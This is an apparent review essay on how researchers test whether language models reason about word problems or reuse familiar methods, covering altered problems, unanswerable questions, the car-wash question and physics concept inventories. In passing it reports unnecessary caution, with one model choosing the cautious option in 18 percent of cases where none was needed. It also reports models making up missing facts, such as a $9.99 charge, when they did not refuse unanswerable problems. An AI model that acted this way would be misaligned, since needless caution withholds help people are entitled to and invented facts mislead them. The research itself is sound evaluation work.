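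By these standards, there is little evidence that strong recent models solve school problems by remembering them. Their accuracy mostly drops by a few points or less, and careless errors, larger numbers or faulty test items could explain much of that. The evidence is stronger for some small, older models, but even for Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B it depends on ruling out other causes.

A solver can do well on isomorphic variants by using a surface heuristic. If it has learned to divide twice, multiply and add whenever a cook peels and sautés, it will be right on all 2,096 sets of numbers. But it will do the same calculation, and get the wrong answer, if the story adds that a helper does the peeling while the cook is at the stove. To expose a rule like this one or Benny's, the tester has to change the structure of the problem as well as its surface.

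## Problems on which the familiar method gives a wrong answer

Sophia, the cook in Variant A, needs 21 minutes to peel 60 onions and sauté them in three batches of 20. If a helper does all the peeling at the same rate of 10 onions a minute, Sophia can start sautéing after 2 minutes, when the first batch is ready, and finish at 17 minutes. The numbers in the problem are the same, so a solver that has learned to add the peeling and sautéing times will still answer 21.

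These items look like familiar problems but require a different solution. Let *h*(*x*) be the answer that the familiar method gives to item *x*, and *c*(*x*) the correct answer. On ordinary items and their isomorphic variants, *h*(*x*) = *c*(*x*). The tester looks for an item *x*′ that resembles *x* but has *h*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*′). A solver that answers *h*(*x*′) has probably used the familiar method. If it gives any other wrong answer, the tester knows that something failed but not what. The new item should also be about as easy as the original, because a solver may fail a harder one for lack of skill. Many of the items used in AI research don't meet this condition.

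### Planks, ropes and the age of a captain

In a 1980 French study, researchers told first- and second-graders that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. According to Strohmaier and colleagues, 78 percent of the children calculated an answer from the two numbers, such as 36.

Mathematics educators usually describe solving a word problem as two steps. The solver first builds a situation model, a mental picture of the story, and then turns it into mathematics. In direct translation, the solver skips the first step and calculates from the numbers and keywords. The children who calculated a captain's age from the number of animals may have known that the answer made no sense, but thought that school problems don't have to make sense and that the teacher wanted a number. Alan Schoenfeld called this the suspension of sense-making.

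Direct translation works on standard problems, which a solver can answer by operating on the given numbers. It fails on problematic problems, where that calculation ignores a difficulty in the situation. These are classic examples:

| Problem | Direct translation | What the situation requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many 1-metre planks can Steve saw from four planks of 2.5 metres? | 4 × 2.5 = 10 | 8, because each plank yields two and the half-metre pieces are left over |
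| Four grandchildren share 18 balloons equally. How many does each get? | 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 | 4, with two balloons left |
| How many 1.5-metre ropes must a man tie together to reach between poles 12 metres apart? | 12 ÷ 1.5 = 8 | More than 8, because the knots use up rope |
| Sven's record for 50 metres breaststroke is 54 seconds. How long does he need for 200 metres? | 4 × 54 = 216 seconds | Longer, because he will tire |

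If Steve had bought four 2.5-litre containers of water, he could have filled ten 1-litre bottles. The same calculation gives the wrong answer for wood, so the solver has to know how wood and water differ to decide when to use it.

### Five OpenAI models on 287 word problems

Strohmaier and colleagues first asked which word problems AI researchers use to test language models. They screened 1,061 pre-2025 papers and preprints and kept 213 studies, which drew on 84 collections of problems. Standard problems dominated the popular collections, and only three studies used classic tasks from research on mathematics education. A model could therefore do well on nearly all the problems in this literature without reasoning about the situations they describe.

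They then ran their own test on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5. The 287 problems were 100 each from GSM8K and SVAMP (another popular collection), 48 typical of mathematics education, and 39 from the classic studies of sense-making. Each model answered every problem five times, which gave 7,175 answers. The first author sorted all of them by hand into five categories:

| Category | What the model did |
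|---|---|
| Wrong | Made an error in the numbers, the operation or the calculation |
| Solved | Calculated with the given numbers as if nothing were amiss |
| Noticed | Remarked on the difficulty but calculated anyway |
| Addressed | Adapted the problem or made an assumption to deal with the difficulty |
| Declined | Replied that the problem has no meaningful answer |

Whether an answer was acceptable depended on the problem. "Solved" was right for a standard problem and wrong for the planks, where the model had to address the difficulty. For the captain's age, it could address the difficulty or decline. If the story was merely odd, such as one about counting unicorns in Scotland, anything but a wrong answer would do. These are the shares of acceptable answers:

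| Problems | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic problematic problems | 51.3% | 56.9% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Mathematics education | 79.2% | 84.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| GSM8K | 82.6% | 95.0% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| SVAMP | 78.6% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 92.4% |

The model o3 answered all 213 standard problems correctly all five times, so its unacceptable answers on SVAMP were all to non-standard problems. Strohmaier and colleagues had expected SVAMP to contain only standard problems, but 9 of the 100 they sampled were nonsensical and another 17 had unrealistic stories. Researchers usually mark such collections by comparing numbers automatically, so a model that rightly declined to answer a nonsensical problem would be marked wrong.

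The classic problems were harder. GPT-5 gave an acceptable answer 80 percent of the time, and the researchers remark that it was not substantially better than o3. Over five attempts at each of the 39 problems, GPT-5 gave 156 acceptable answers and o3 gave 155. A set this small cannot show whether progress has stalled. One of the hardest was the rope problem, which the five models got right only once in 25 total attempts.

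Results also differed by type of problem. On problems that required real-world knowledge, such as the one about planks, the share of answers that addressed the difficulty rose from 47 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo to 85 percent for o3. Models declined to answer nonsensical problems about a third of the time, mostly when the question was plainly unrelated to the story. Even o3 solved 29 percent of the nonsensical problems as if they made sense.

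Contamination may partly explain the successes, but it doesn't explain the failures. The researchers wrote 20 new counterparts for the published problems from PISA, an international school test, because the originals were probably in the models' training data. They wrote none for the planks problem or the captain problem, which textbooks and articles have discussed for decades. A model may give the correct answer of 8 to the planks problem because its training data included discussions of it.

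### Whether models answer bad questions out of cooperation

The models may have detected that a question was flawed and answered it anyway to be helpful. They were told only that they were solving a mathematical word problem, and were not given the option to refuse. People, too, normally assume that a question has an answer. Kim and Jung found that models picked wrong options much less often when told that every option might be wrong.

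Some of the answers fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 calculated that a girl had −3 peaches, called this unusual, and continued with the calculation. On nonsensical problems, models remarked on the difficulty and calculated anyway in from 3 percent (GPT-3.5-turbo) to 16 percent (o3) of their answers. But o3 simply solved a larger share of these problems without any such remark.

To find out whether a model answers flawed problems out of cooperation or because it misses the flaws, a tester can give it flawed and intact versions of the same problems, each with and without permission to refuse. If the model has been answering out of cooperation, permission should make it refuse many more of the flawed problems and hardly any more of the intact ones. If it misses the flaws, permission should change little or increase refusals about equally on both versions.

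Golsefid's prompt told models not to invent an answer if a question lacked information or had a false premise, made-up entities or an impossible scenario. Four models flagged 92 to 95 percent of the questions with missing information. But o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged only 7 to 8 percent of those with impossible premises, while the much weaker Phi-4-mini flagged 47 percent.

Cooperation is a poor explanation for those low figures, since a cooperative model would have followed the instruction to refuse. The models may still have applied a different standard for what counts as impossible. A story about unicorns has an impossible premise, but its arithmetic works, and Strohmaier and colleagues accepted a calculated answer to it. Golsefid also didn't test the models without the permission, so the results don't show how much it helped.

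Smaller reasoning models also often failed to refuse unanswerable problems, even when the prompt allowed it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, used competition problems that other researchers had made unanswerable, for example by deleting key information. The prompt asked for "I don't know" and a reason if a problem could not be solved. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters refused between 17 and 54 percent of the time, and between 31 and 82 percent on a set of simpler word problems. When they didn't refuse, they mostly made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge, or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the reply length limit.

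Liu and colleagues then looked for signs that the models had recognized the flaws. They interrupted the chain of thought and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases in which a model had kept repeating itself, it responded to at least one interruption by saying that it didn't know. They also asked the models to explain why the problems were unanswerable, and the explanations were often correct. This second result is weak evidence, because the request reveals that there is a flaw.

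They also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. By the end of the chain of thought, the classifier could tell answerable from unanswerable problems, mostly with over 80 percent accuracy. This shows that the information was present, though a model may not use everything a classifier can extract. Better evidence comes from an intervention that monitored these internal signs and then encouraged the model to refuse. Refusals on the competition problems rose to between 61 and 78 percent, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by less than 3 points.

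These models, at least, often seem to answer out of habit even when they have detected the flaw and the prompt allows them to refuse. This resembles the suspension of sense-making in children more than a simple failure to understand.

### Whether models use the situation at all

Strohmaier and colleagues see their results as evidence that language models bypass the situation model and don't make sense of word problems. Part of this view can be tested by changing only the situation in a problem, because a solver that never takes the situation into account should keep giving the same answer.

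One such problem spread on social media in February 2026. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of 53 models in a later evaluation answered correctly on every trial.

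Li and colleagues point out that the right answer is ambiguous too. A model may say "drive" because it has registered where the car must be, or because it always recommends driving. They therefore paired each question with one in which a small edit removed the hidden requirement, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. They measured

*S* = *p*(cautious action when the requirement applies) − *p*(cautious action when it does not)

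where the cautious action is the one that satisfies the requirement, such as driving. *S* is 1 for a solver whose choice always follows the requirement and 0 for one that ignores it. Ten models answered 100 pairs on everyday choices, seven times each. These are some of the results, with the choices of the people who checked the questions:

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
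| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

If models ignored unstated facts about the situation, *S* would be close to 0. It was above 0.4 for all ten models, and the best model matched the raters, whose score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to decide which questions to keep. So models do take the situation into account in their behaviour, at least for everyday choices. Li and colleagues make no claim about whether they do so using anything like a situation model.

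The pairs also reveal unnecessary caution, which problematic problems alone would miss. Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice every time it was needed, but also in 18 percent of the cases where it wasn't. Similarly, a model may have learned that word problems about planks are trick questions, and a tester who asks only about planks won't find out. Asking about the water bottles as well would show whether the model's answer depends on the material.

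Another of their experiments supports a weaker version of the claim by Strohmaier and colleagues. In seven open models, they measured the preference for walking over driving at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop. If *s*(*d*) is the strength of the preference at distance *d*, then approximately

*s*(*d*) for the car wash = *s*(*d*) for coffee + δ

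where δ is a roughly constant negative number. The need to bring the car made driving more attractive at every distance, but six of the seven models still preferred to walk when the car wash was near. They switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. They treated the car's location as one consideration among others, although it settles the matter. The method read the preference off directly, before the models could write any chain of thought, and models that reason first may behave differently.

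Models still have the most trouble with hidden requirements that an object be present. On a broader set of questions, they met these requirements 61.5 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 met them 60.6 percent of the time. Models met other kinds of hidden requirements, such as that a shop must offer the service, 82 to 93 percent of the time.

A failure of this kind may depend on the prompt as much as on the model. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials with a short prompt that structured its reasoning, and every answer mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. When the researchers put the same instructions inside two longer prompts, it was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. Only two of those six correct answers mentioned the car's location, and five other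 answers mentioned it but still recommended walking.

### Children's difficulties, stage by stage

Solvers who use direct translation should also make mistakes when a keyword suggests the wrong operation. Suppose Alice has 5 apples and the question is how many Bob has. If Bob has 3 fewer than Alice, "fewer" suggests subtraction, which gives the correct answer, 2. If the problem instead says that Alice has 3 more than Bob, the answer is still 2, but "more" suggests addition, which gives 8. Children find the second wording harder.

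Opedal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?*, tested whether models share this difficulty and two others. They divided problem solving into understanding the text, planning the solution and carrying out the arithmetic, and chose one known difficulty of children for each stage. For each test, they generated 500 new pairs of problems that differed as little as possible apart from the feature in question. The last column shows the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model they tested, when it wrote a chain of thought:

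| Stage | Easier for children | Harder for children | GPT-4 Turbo, easier and harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the text | Keyword suggests the right operation | Keyword suggests the opposite operation | 90.4% and 72.4% |
| Planning the solution | Someone gives or receives things | Someone has more or fewer than another person | 99.2% and 91.4% |
| Doing the arithmetic | No carrying or borrowing | Carrying or borrowing | 99.6% and 99.6% |

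Misleading keywords lowered accuracy significantly in 20 of 23 combinations of model and prompt. Comparisons were harder than transfers in nearly all of them, but carrying made a significant difference in only one. The researchers conclude that models share children's difficulties in the first two stages but not in the third.

The keyword result is solid, but the researchers scored answers only as right or wrong. Counting how many wrong answers were the ones the keyword suggests, like the 8 apples, would have given better evidence about the cause. The planning result may partly reflect the same keyword effect. Opedal and colleagues chose at random whether a comparison had a helpful or a misleading keyword, so about half of the comparisons were misleading, while the transfer problems had no misleading keywords. Misleading keywords lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 18 points. With that loss on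 half of the comparisons, we would expect a gap of about 9 points between comparison and transfer problems, and the actual gap was 7.8.

The absence of a carry effect is less certain for the weakest models. All four versions of Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters did worse on problems with carries, by 5 to 7 points, when they answered directly. These differences were not statistically significant after correcting for testing many models at once, but they were all in the same direction.

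Models also seem to struggle with carries in a different way from children. A model writes a sum from left to right, so it has to account for a carry into a digit before it has worked out the digits further right. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, which suggests no carry into the hundreds. But 7 + 5 carries 1 into the tens, which makes 10 and carries again, so the answer is 402. Tests for children only distinguish sums that involve carrying from sums that don't, so they can easily miss a model's difficulty with carries that depend on other carries. The length of a chain of carries is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that models did better on some sums with long chains than on more varied sums with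 shorter ones.

Opedal and colleagues suggest that models acquired the first two difficulties from their training data. In three public collections of word problems, they found 15 comparison problems with a helpful keyword and 3 with a misleading one. They estimated that the collections contained about 260 transfer problems and 18 comparison problems. Their explanation is plausible but hard to verify, because developers had not published what the models were trained on. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 18-point gap may not apply to current ones.

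### Numbers that do not matter

Most school problems require every number they include, so a solver can get by with the rule "use every number". That rule fails when a problem includes irrelevant information. In one problem from the GSM-IC collection, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4. Her mother's monthly rent is $10, and the solver must find Lucy's balance. The answer is $76, but a solver that also subtracts the rent gets $66.

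Early language models often made this mistake. The survey *Beyond Accuracy* (2024) reports the finding that irrelevant sentences distracted GPT-3.5 and a related model, especially when they shared words with the rest of the problem. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) studied this overlap more closely in *First Heuristic Then Rational*. In a question about Judy's apples, a model is more likely to use an irrelevant sentence about Judy's mother than one about a stranger. When they added sentences with this kind of overlap to problems from GSM8K, GPT-4 used them in 35.5 percent of its solutions, compared with 21.1 percent for other irrelevant sentences. For Google's PaLM 2, the figures were 57.9 and 18.4 percent.

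These percentages count solutions that mentioned the sentence at least once, and many of them may still have reached the right answer. In a second experiment with five-step problems, models used the distracting sentences most in the early steps and less as they approached the answer. Aoki and colleagues infer that the models could plan only a few steps ahead and relied on shared words until the goal was close.

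The GSM-NoOp problems of Mirzadeh and colleagues had a larger effect. Each adds a clause that seems relevant but should not change the calculation, and models' accuracy fell by up to 65 percent. Some of these clauses are ambiguous. If a story about counting apples mentions that five are bruised, a reader may reasonably assume the writer wants them left out.

Later models mostly ignore irrelevant sentences. With such sentences added, o4-mini reached 96.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94.7 percent on Golsefid's weighted score, close to their accuracy on the original problems. But GPT-4o-mini fell from 89.3 to 68.3 percent. Phi-4-mini, which was weaker on the original problems, stayed at about 73 percent, so weaker models are not always more easily distracted.

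### Competition problems that defeat a known method

School problems are too easy to reveal many failures in strong models. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to MATH, a benchmark based on American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of its hardest problems and wrote two new versions of each. The original method still worked on the simple version. The hard version looked almost the same as the original problem, but the original method no longer worked. Both versions had to have a different answer from the original, so a memorised answer would always be wrong.

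In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a particular order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter was sitting next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must be in the middle, which leaves 10 × 2 = 20 of the 720 ordered choices, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that all three must be sitting consecutively and answered 1/12.

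All 18 models did worse on the hard versions:

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The drop in accuracy alone does not show that models kept using the old method. Huang and colleagues asked for hard versions that require deeper understanding and more skill. Common changes were raising the degree of a polynomial or making numbers too large for trial and error. Even a student with no habitual method would do worse on these problems.

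The researchers manually inspected 20 errors on problems that the model had solved in an easier version. They attributed 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. These estimates are rough, since 8 cases out of 20 are compatible with a true share between about 19 and 64 percent. Since o1-mini failed about a fifth of the hard versions, memorised methods perhaps caused errors on 8 or 9 percent of them. The model did not make these errors consistently. On one problem that asked for the smallest solution, o1-mini listed all the solutions, as the original had required, in 5 of 20 attempts and answered correctly in the other 15.

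For most models, less than a tenth of the wrong answers on hard versions matched the original problem's answer, although the share was higher for three of the strongest models. The full solutions were almost never copies of the original solutions. The models had misread the new condition as the old one rather than recited a solution.

Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution before asking for the new version. This helped nearly all the models when the changes were simple. When the changes were hard, it corrected many wrong answers but also made many right answers wrong, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. A solved example seems to create the habit that the hard version is meant to expose. Teachers see a similar effect when, as in Skemp's example, an exercise on exterior angles follows ten problems on the angles of a triangle.

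A better control for difficulty is to make the altered problem easier. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) started with problems about people working together, where the output depends on the number of people, and changed working to walking. Five people walking together cover no more ground than three, so the number of people no longer matters. Human participants found the new problems easier, but the language models did worse on them, and in 52.8 percent of their errors they still used the number of people in the calculation. Added difficulty can't explain these results, so they are clearer evidence of habit than the larger drops in *MATH-Perturb*, though they also come from 2024 models.

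Ordinary competition problems have since become too easy to separate the best models. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for 500 problems from the same benchmark, listed Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4 percent in January 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running new models on it. Huang and colleagues have added later reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to their own leaderboard, but these date from early 2025. Current models would probably solve most of the hard versions, which have also been public long enough to appear in training data. A tester would learn more from a new set of altered problems if each came with the wrong answer that the old method produces, because the tester could then trace even a few failures to that method.

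## Misconception inventories given to models

*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced a multiple-choice physics test on force and motion and listed the wrong options that suggest each of 28 misconceptions. The test became the model for later concept inventories, which are validated multiple-choice tests whose wrong options represent documented misconceptions. An inventory covers a concept with many items, so one lucky or careless answer has little effect on the result.

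### How educators build an inventory

The Force Concept Inventory requires no calculation. One item asks about the forces in a head-on collision between a large truck and a small car:

| Option | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The truck exerts the greater force | Greater mass implies greater force |
| The car exerts the greater force | No misconception on the list |
| Neither exerts a force, and the car is crushed because it is in the way | Obstacles exert no force |
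| Only the truck exerts a force | Greater mass implies greater force |
| Both exert the same force | Newton's third law (correct) |

Three other items have options that suggest the "greater mass" idea, so a student who holds it should choose one of them more than once. The repetition is needed because some options are ambiguous. A student who picks one particular wrong answer in the fifth item could believe that gravity gets stronger as an object falls, or that gravity acts only after the push that started the motion has worn off.

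McGinness (2025), in *The Benefits and Challenges of a Quantum Computing Concept Inventory*, summarises Wendy Adams and Carl Wieman's standard procedure for building such tests. Experts first agree on the important concepts, and the developers draft questions about them. Students then think aloud while answering the drafts. The developers check whether the students read the questions as intended, and use their wrong answers as distractors. Finally, many students take the test so the developers can check it statistically.

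Interviews connect an answer option to the idea behind it. Two wrong options in the Force Concept Inventory don't mention living things or effort, but Hestenes and colleagues took them as signs of the belief that only active agents exert forces, because students gave that reason when asked to justify their choice. They also decided to accept a second answer to an item involving air pressure, because hardly anyone at any level chose the strictly correct one and only two of the 16 graduate students they interviewed really understood buoyancy.

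For the statistical check, developers calculate classical measures such as discrimination and reliability. They can also use the Rasch model, which puts people and items on a single scale. If *P* is the chance of a right answer, then

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = θ − *b*

where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. According to this model, an item that is harder for one test-taker is harder for all of them. Developers check whether students' answers fit, and revise or drop items that don't.

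Physics professors tend to find the Force Concept Inventory trivial until they see their students' results. In ordinary Arizona high-school classes, the average score rose from 27 percent before the course to 48 percent after it, on a test where guessing would give about 20 percent. Hestenes and colleagues set 80 percent as the threshold for Newtonian thinking, arguing that students who lack it choose Newtonian answers only some of the time. Like a keystone set, the threshold works only if the test-taker's possible misunderstandings are the ones that people have.

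### From ChatGPT to 54 inventories

Soon after ChatGPT's release, researchers gave it the Force Concept Inventory. *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023) reports a score of 18 out of 30, about that of a learner who has just grasped the basic concepts. Changing surface features of the questions made no difference, so ChatGPT was probably not just matching their wording. In *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, West (2023) found that the next model scored much higher. These models could not read pictures, so researchers described the drawings in words, as in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (2023).

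The largest study so far is by Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*. They gave GPT-4o screenshots of 54 inventories, in up to 35 languages, and asked each item three times. In English, it averaged 71.1 percent, with scores on individual inventories ranging from 27 to 97 percent. In about 69 percent of the comparisons, it beat the published average of students who had taken the relevant course. On the Force Concept Inventory, it scored 74 percent in Polish but only 20 percent in Punjabi, which is no better than guessing.

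Across all languages, GPT-4o correctly answered 81 percent of items without a picture, 79 percent of items with an unnecessary picture, and 49 percent of items that required using the picture. A low score on an inventory full of diagrams is therefore weak evidence of a misconception.

GPT-4o also repeated its mistakes. When it got an item wrong all three times, it chose the same wrong option each time in 53 percent of cases. Random choice among the four wrong options would produce 6 percent. Random slips can't explain this, but the cause need not be a misconception. In one Force Concept Inventory item, the options are drawn into a picture of a ball swinging in a circle. GPT-4o chose the same wrong option in 88 of 96 answers across 32 languages and the right one only once, although its explanations were often physically reasonable. It was probably misreading the labels on the drawing rather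 than applying a wrong idea about physics.

Most of this work is in physics, though *An Assessment of ChatGPT 4o's Performance on Mechanical Engineering Concept Inventories* (2025) extends it to mechanical engineering. There are fewer results for mathematics, but Kortemeyer and colleagues included two mathematical tests. GPT-4o scored 83 percent on the Calculus Concept Inventory, where published student averages are 50 and 52 percent, but only 60 percent on a test of vectors, where students average 68 percent. Mathematics was among the subjects in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell most when a question required a picture, so the vector score may reflect trouble reading diagrams more than trouble with vectors.

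*Generative AI Takes a Statistics Exam* (McGee and Sadler, 2025) reports results on a 40-item test of what students should understand after an introductory statistics course. GPT-3.5 scored 48 percent and GPT-4 70 percent. Over three statistics exams, GPT-3.5, which could not read images, failed all 30 questions that included one, while GPT-4 got 20 right. Researchers do not seem to have published a comparable study with an algebra inventory. The calculus and statistics results are only total scores, so they don't show whether models share students' misconceptions about limits or averages.

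Newer models make fewer errors for researchers to study. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), recent models did so well on quantum mechanics questions that the test could no longer distinguish between them. Electromagnetism remained the hardest subject, and the remaining weaknesses were in spatial reasoning.

### An inventory that models had not seen

Most of the physics inventories in these studies had been public for years, so contamination may have raised the scores. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, by Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, avoids this problem by using the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, a new 21-item test of how motion looks to different observers, such as someone on a bridge and someone on a passing boat. Neither the items nor the answers were online when the researchers tested three models in December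 2025 and January 2026. The inventory's developers at the University of Trento had developed it using interviews, expert review, pilot studies, classical statistics and the Rasch model.

Each model answered every item 30 times, for a total of 1,890 answers, and the researchers compared the results with those of 267 first-year physics students. They later repeated the test on GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode switched on:

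| Test-taker | Average accuracy | Items always right | Items right less than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73% | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 86% | 11 | 2 |
| Students | 62% | 0 | 7 |

Memory of the items cannot explain these high scores, although the underlying physics is standard textbook material. The ranking of the models is less informative, because the OpenAI model ran with reasoning off while both Gemini models reasoned at full length. The researchers wanted the same randomness setting for all three models, and OpenAI let them choose it only with reasoning off. The gap between the two Gemini models is also unreliable, because two items account for three-quarters of it. Gemini 3 Pro's successor answered one of those two items correctly every time.

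### Reading the picture, reasoning and choosing an answer

Tufino and colleagues asked the models to describe the picture, work through the physics, and then choose an option. They marked all the responses, including those with right answers, on three separate questions:

- Did the model describe the picture correctly?
- Did it apply the right physics to the scene it described, whether or not that description was correct?
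- Did its chosen option follow from its reasoning?

One item shows why the separation matters. Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes on a boat moving along the river at speed *u*. A drone flies straight across the river at speed *w*, as measured by Roberto. Alice also sees it move backwards at speed *u*, so she measures its speed as √(*w*² + *u*²), which is always greater than *w*. About 84 percent of students answered correctly. GPT-5.2 answered all 30 times that no one could tell which observer measures the higher speed without knowing the speeds.

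This looks like a misconception about relative motion, but GPT-5.2 had described the drone as flying partly in the boat's direction. If the angle between their paths is φ, the drone's speed for Alice is

√(*w*² + *u*² − 2*wu* cos φ)

When φ is less than 90 degrees, this can be greater or less than *w*, depending on the speeds. GPT-5.2 gave an answer that would have been right for a different picture, and the researchers marked its physics as correct in all 30 responses.

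Most failures involved a misread picture. Gemini 3 Flash made 19 errors and Gemini 3 Pro made 72, and all of them included a wrong description of the scene. Only eight of Pro's errors also included wrong physics. GPT-5.2's errors were more varied, but 114 of its 168 came from four items where misreading the picture was the main problem.

A wrong description doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, however. In an item about a liquid on a frictionless slope, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of 30 responses but chose the right option every time, because the part it misread mattered only to a wrong option. To find out how many errors come from misreading pictures, a tester could give the same items with accurate descriptions in words, as researchers once did for models that couldn't process images. If the errors disappear, they came from misreading the pictures rather than from faulty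 physics.

Switching on GPT-5.2's reasoning also helped to separate the causes:

| Item | Main problem with reasoning off | Off | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone over a river | Picture | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| Liquid on a frictionless slope | Picture | 7% | 60% | 90% |
| Liquid on a slope with friction | Picture | 3% | 23% | 13% |
| Pendulum in free fall | Physics, and an answer that didn't follow from it | 60% | 100% | 100% |
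| Orbital motion | Physics | 43% | 97% | 93% |

Reasoning nearly eliminated the physics errors, so these were not entrenched misconceptions. Tufino and colleagues conclude that reasoning does little to reduce errors in reading pictures. The results for the drone and the slope with friction fit this conclusion, but accuracy on the frictionless slope rose from 7 to 90 percent. Either the model corrected its reading of the picture while reasoning, or misreading the picture was not the only cause of its errors. The markers could judge only what a model wrote about a picture, and wrong expectations about the physics may cause a model to describe a picture incorrectly.

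Another failure was caused by the word "comoving", which the translator of the Italian test had used in the first item for a reference frame fixed to a body. In English, the word has a technical meaning in relativity theory. GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer 97 percent of the time on this item, which 87 percent of students had got right. When the researchers replaced "comoving" with "attached", the model answered correctly 80 percent of the time. Their main figures include only the corrected result. The original wording would have lowered GPT-5.2's average over the whole test by almost 4 points. Both Gemini models got the item right with either word.

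### Whether models and students make the same errors

When a model failed an item, it usually chose the same distractor repeatedly, while students' wrong answers varied more. On the frictionless slope item, GPT-5.2 chose one distractor in 93 percent of its answers, while 30 percent of students chose their most popular distractor. Tufino and colleagues infer that AI errors and student misconceptions come from different mechanisms.

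The difference in spread is poor evidence for this because it compares 30 runs of one model with 267 people. A student who answered the same item 30 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, would probably also repeat one answer. The researchers supported the comparison with a statistical test based on entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers that each option receives. Entropy is zero whenever all the answers are the same, even if they are all correct. The models were correct more often than the students, so their answers would have been more concentrated even if their errors had been scattered.

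The distractors that the models chose are more informative. In the published results, there are 20 cases of a model making errors on an item, and in seven of them the model's most common wrong answer was also the most common one among students. Choosing at random among three distractors would produce about as many matches. GPT-5.2 matched the students on four items, but it answered each of them correctly at least three-quarters of the time. It did not match the students on any of the five items it failed most often. Liu and colleagues found more agreement between models and students. Misread pictures are a likely reason for the difference, since they lead to errors that students seldom make.

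For the drone, all three models also had the same most common wrong answer, which differed from the students'. This agreement is better evidence of errors specific to models than one model repeating an error, though two of the three models come from the same company.

The items that were hard for students were not especially hard for GPT-5.2 either. Across the 21 items, the correlation between its accuracy with reasoning off and the students' accuracy is only 0.23. This conflicts with the assumption behind the Rasch model. Some 84 percent of students solved the drone item and 30 percent solved another item, the eleventh. Under the Rasch model, any test-taker's odds of success should be at least 12 times as high on the drone item:

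(0.84/0.16) ÷ (0.30/0.70) ≈ 12

GPT-5.2 failed the drone item every time and solved the eleventh every time. Its average of 73 percent therefore isn't comparable to a student's score of 73 percent. A teacher can roughly predict which items a student with that score will miss, but the same prediction would be wrong for GPT-5.2.

### Starting from the models' own errors

An inventory built for students can also misrecord a model's error if the model's answer is not among the options. On the pendulum item, GPT-5.2 sometimes concluded that the pendulum would move in a straight line, then chose "parabolic motion" as the closest description. Drawing the options from models' wrong answers would make such errors in recording less likely.

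In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) collected such answers in software security. They gave five models tasks ranging from factual questions to programming projects, labelled the errors in answers that scored 60 percent or less, and grouped the labels into 51 misconception patterns. For example, models treated HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, as a defence against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page. Models also confused authentication, which checks who a user is, with authorisation, which checks what the user may do.

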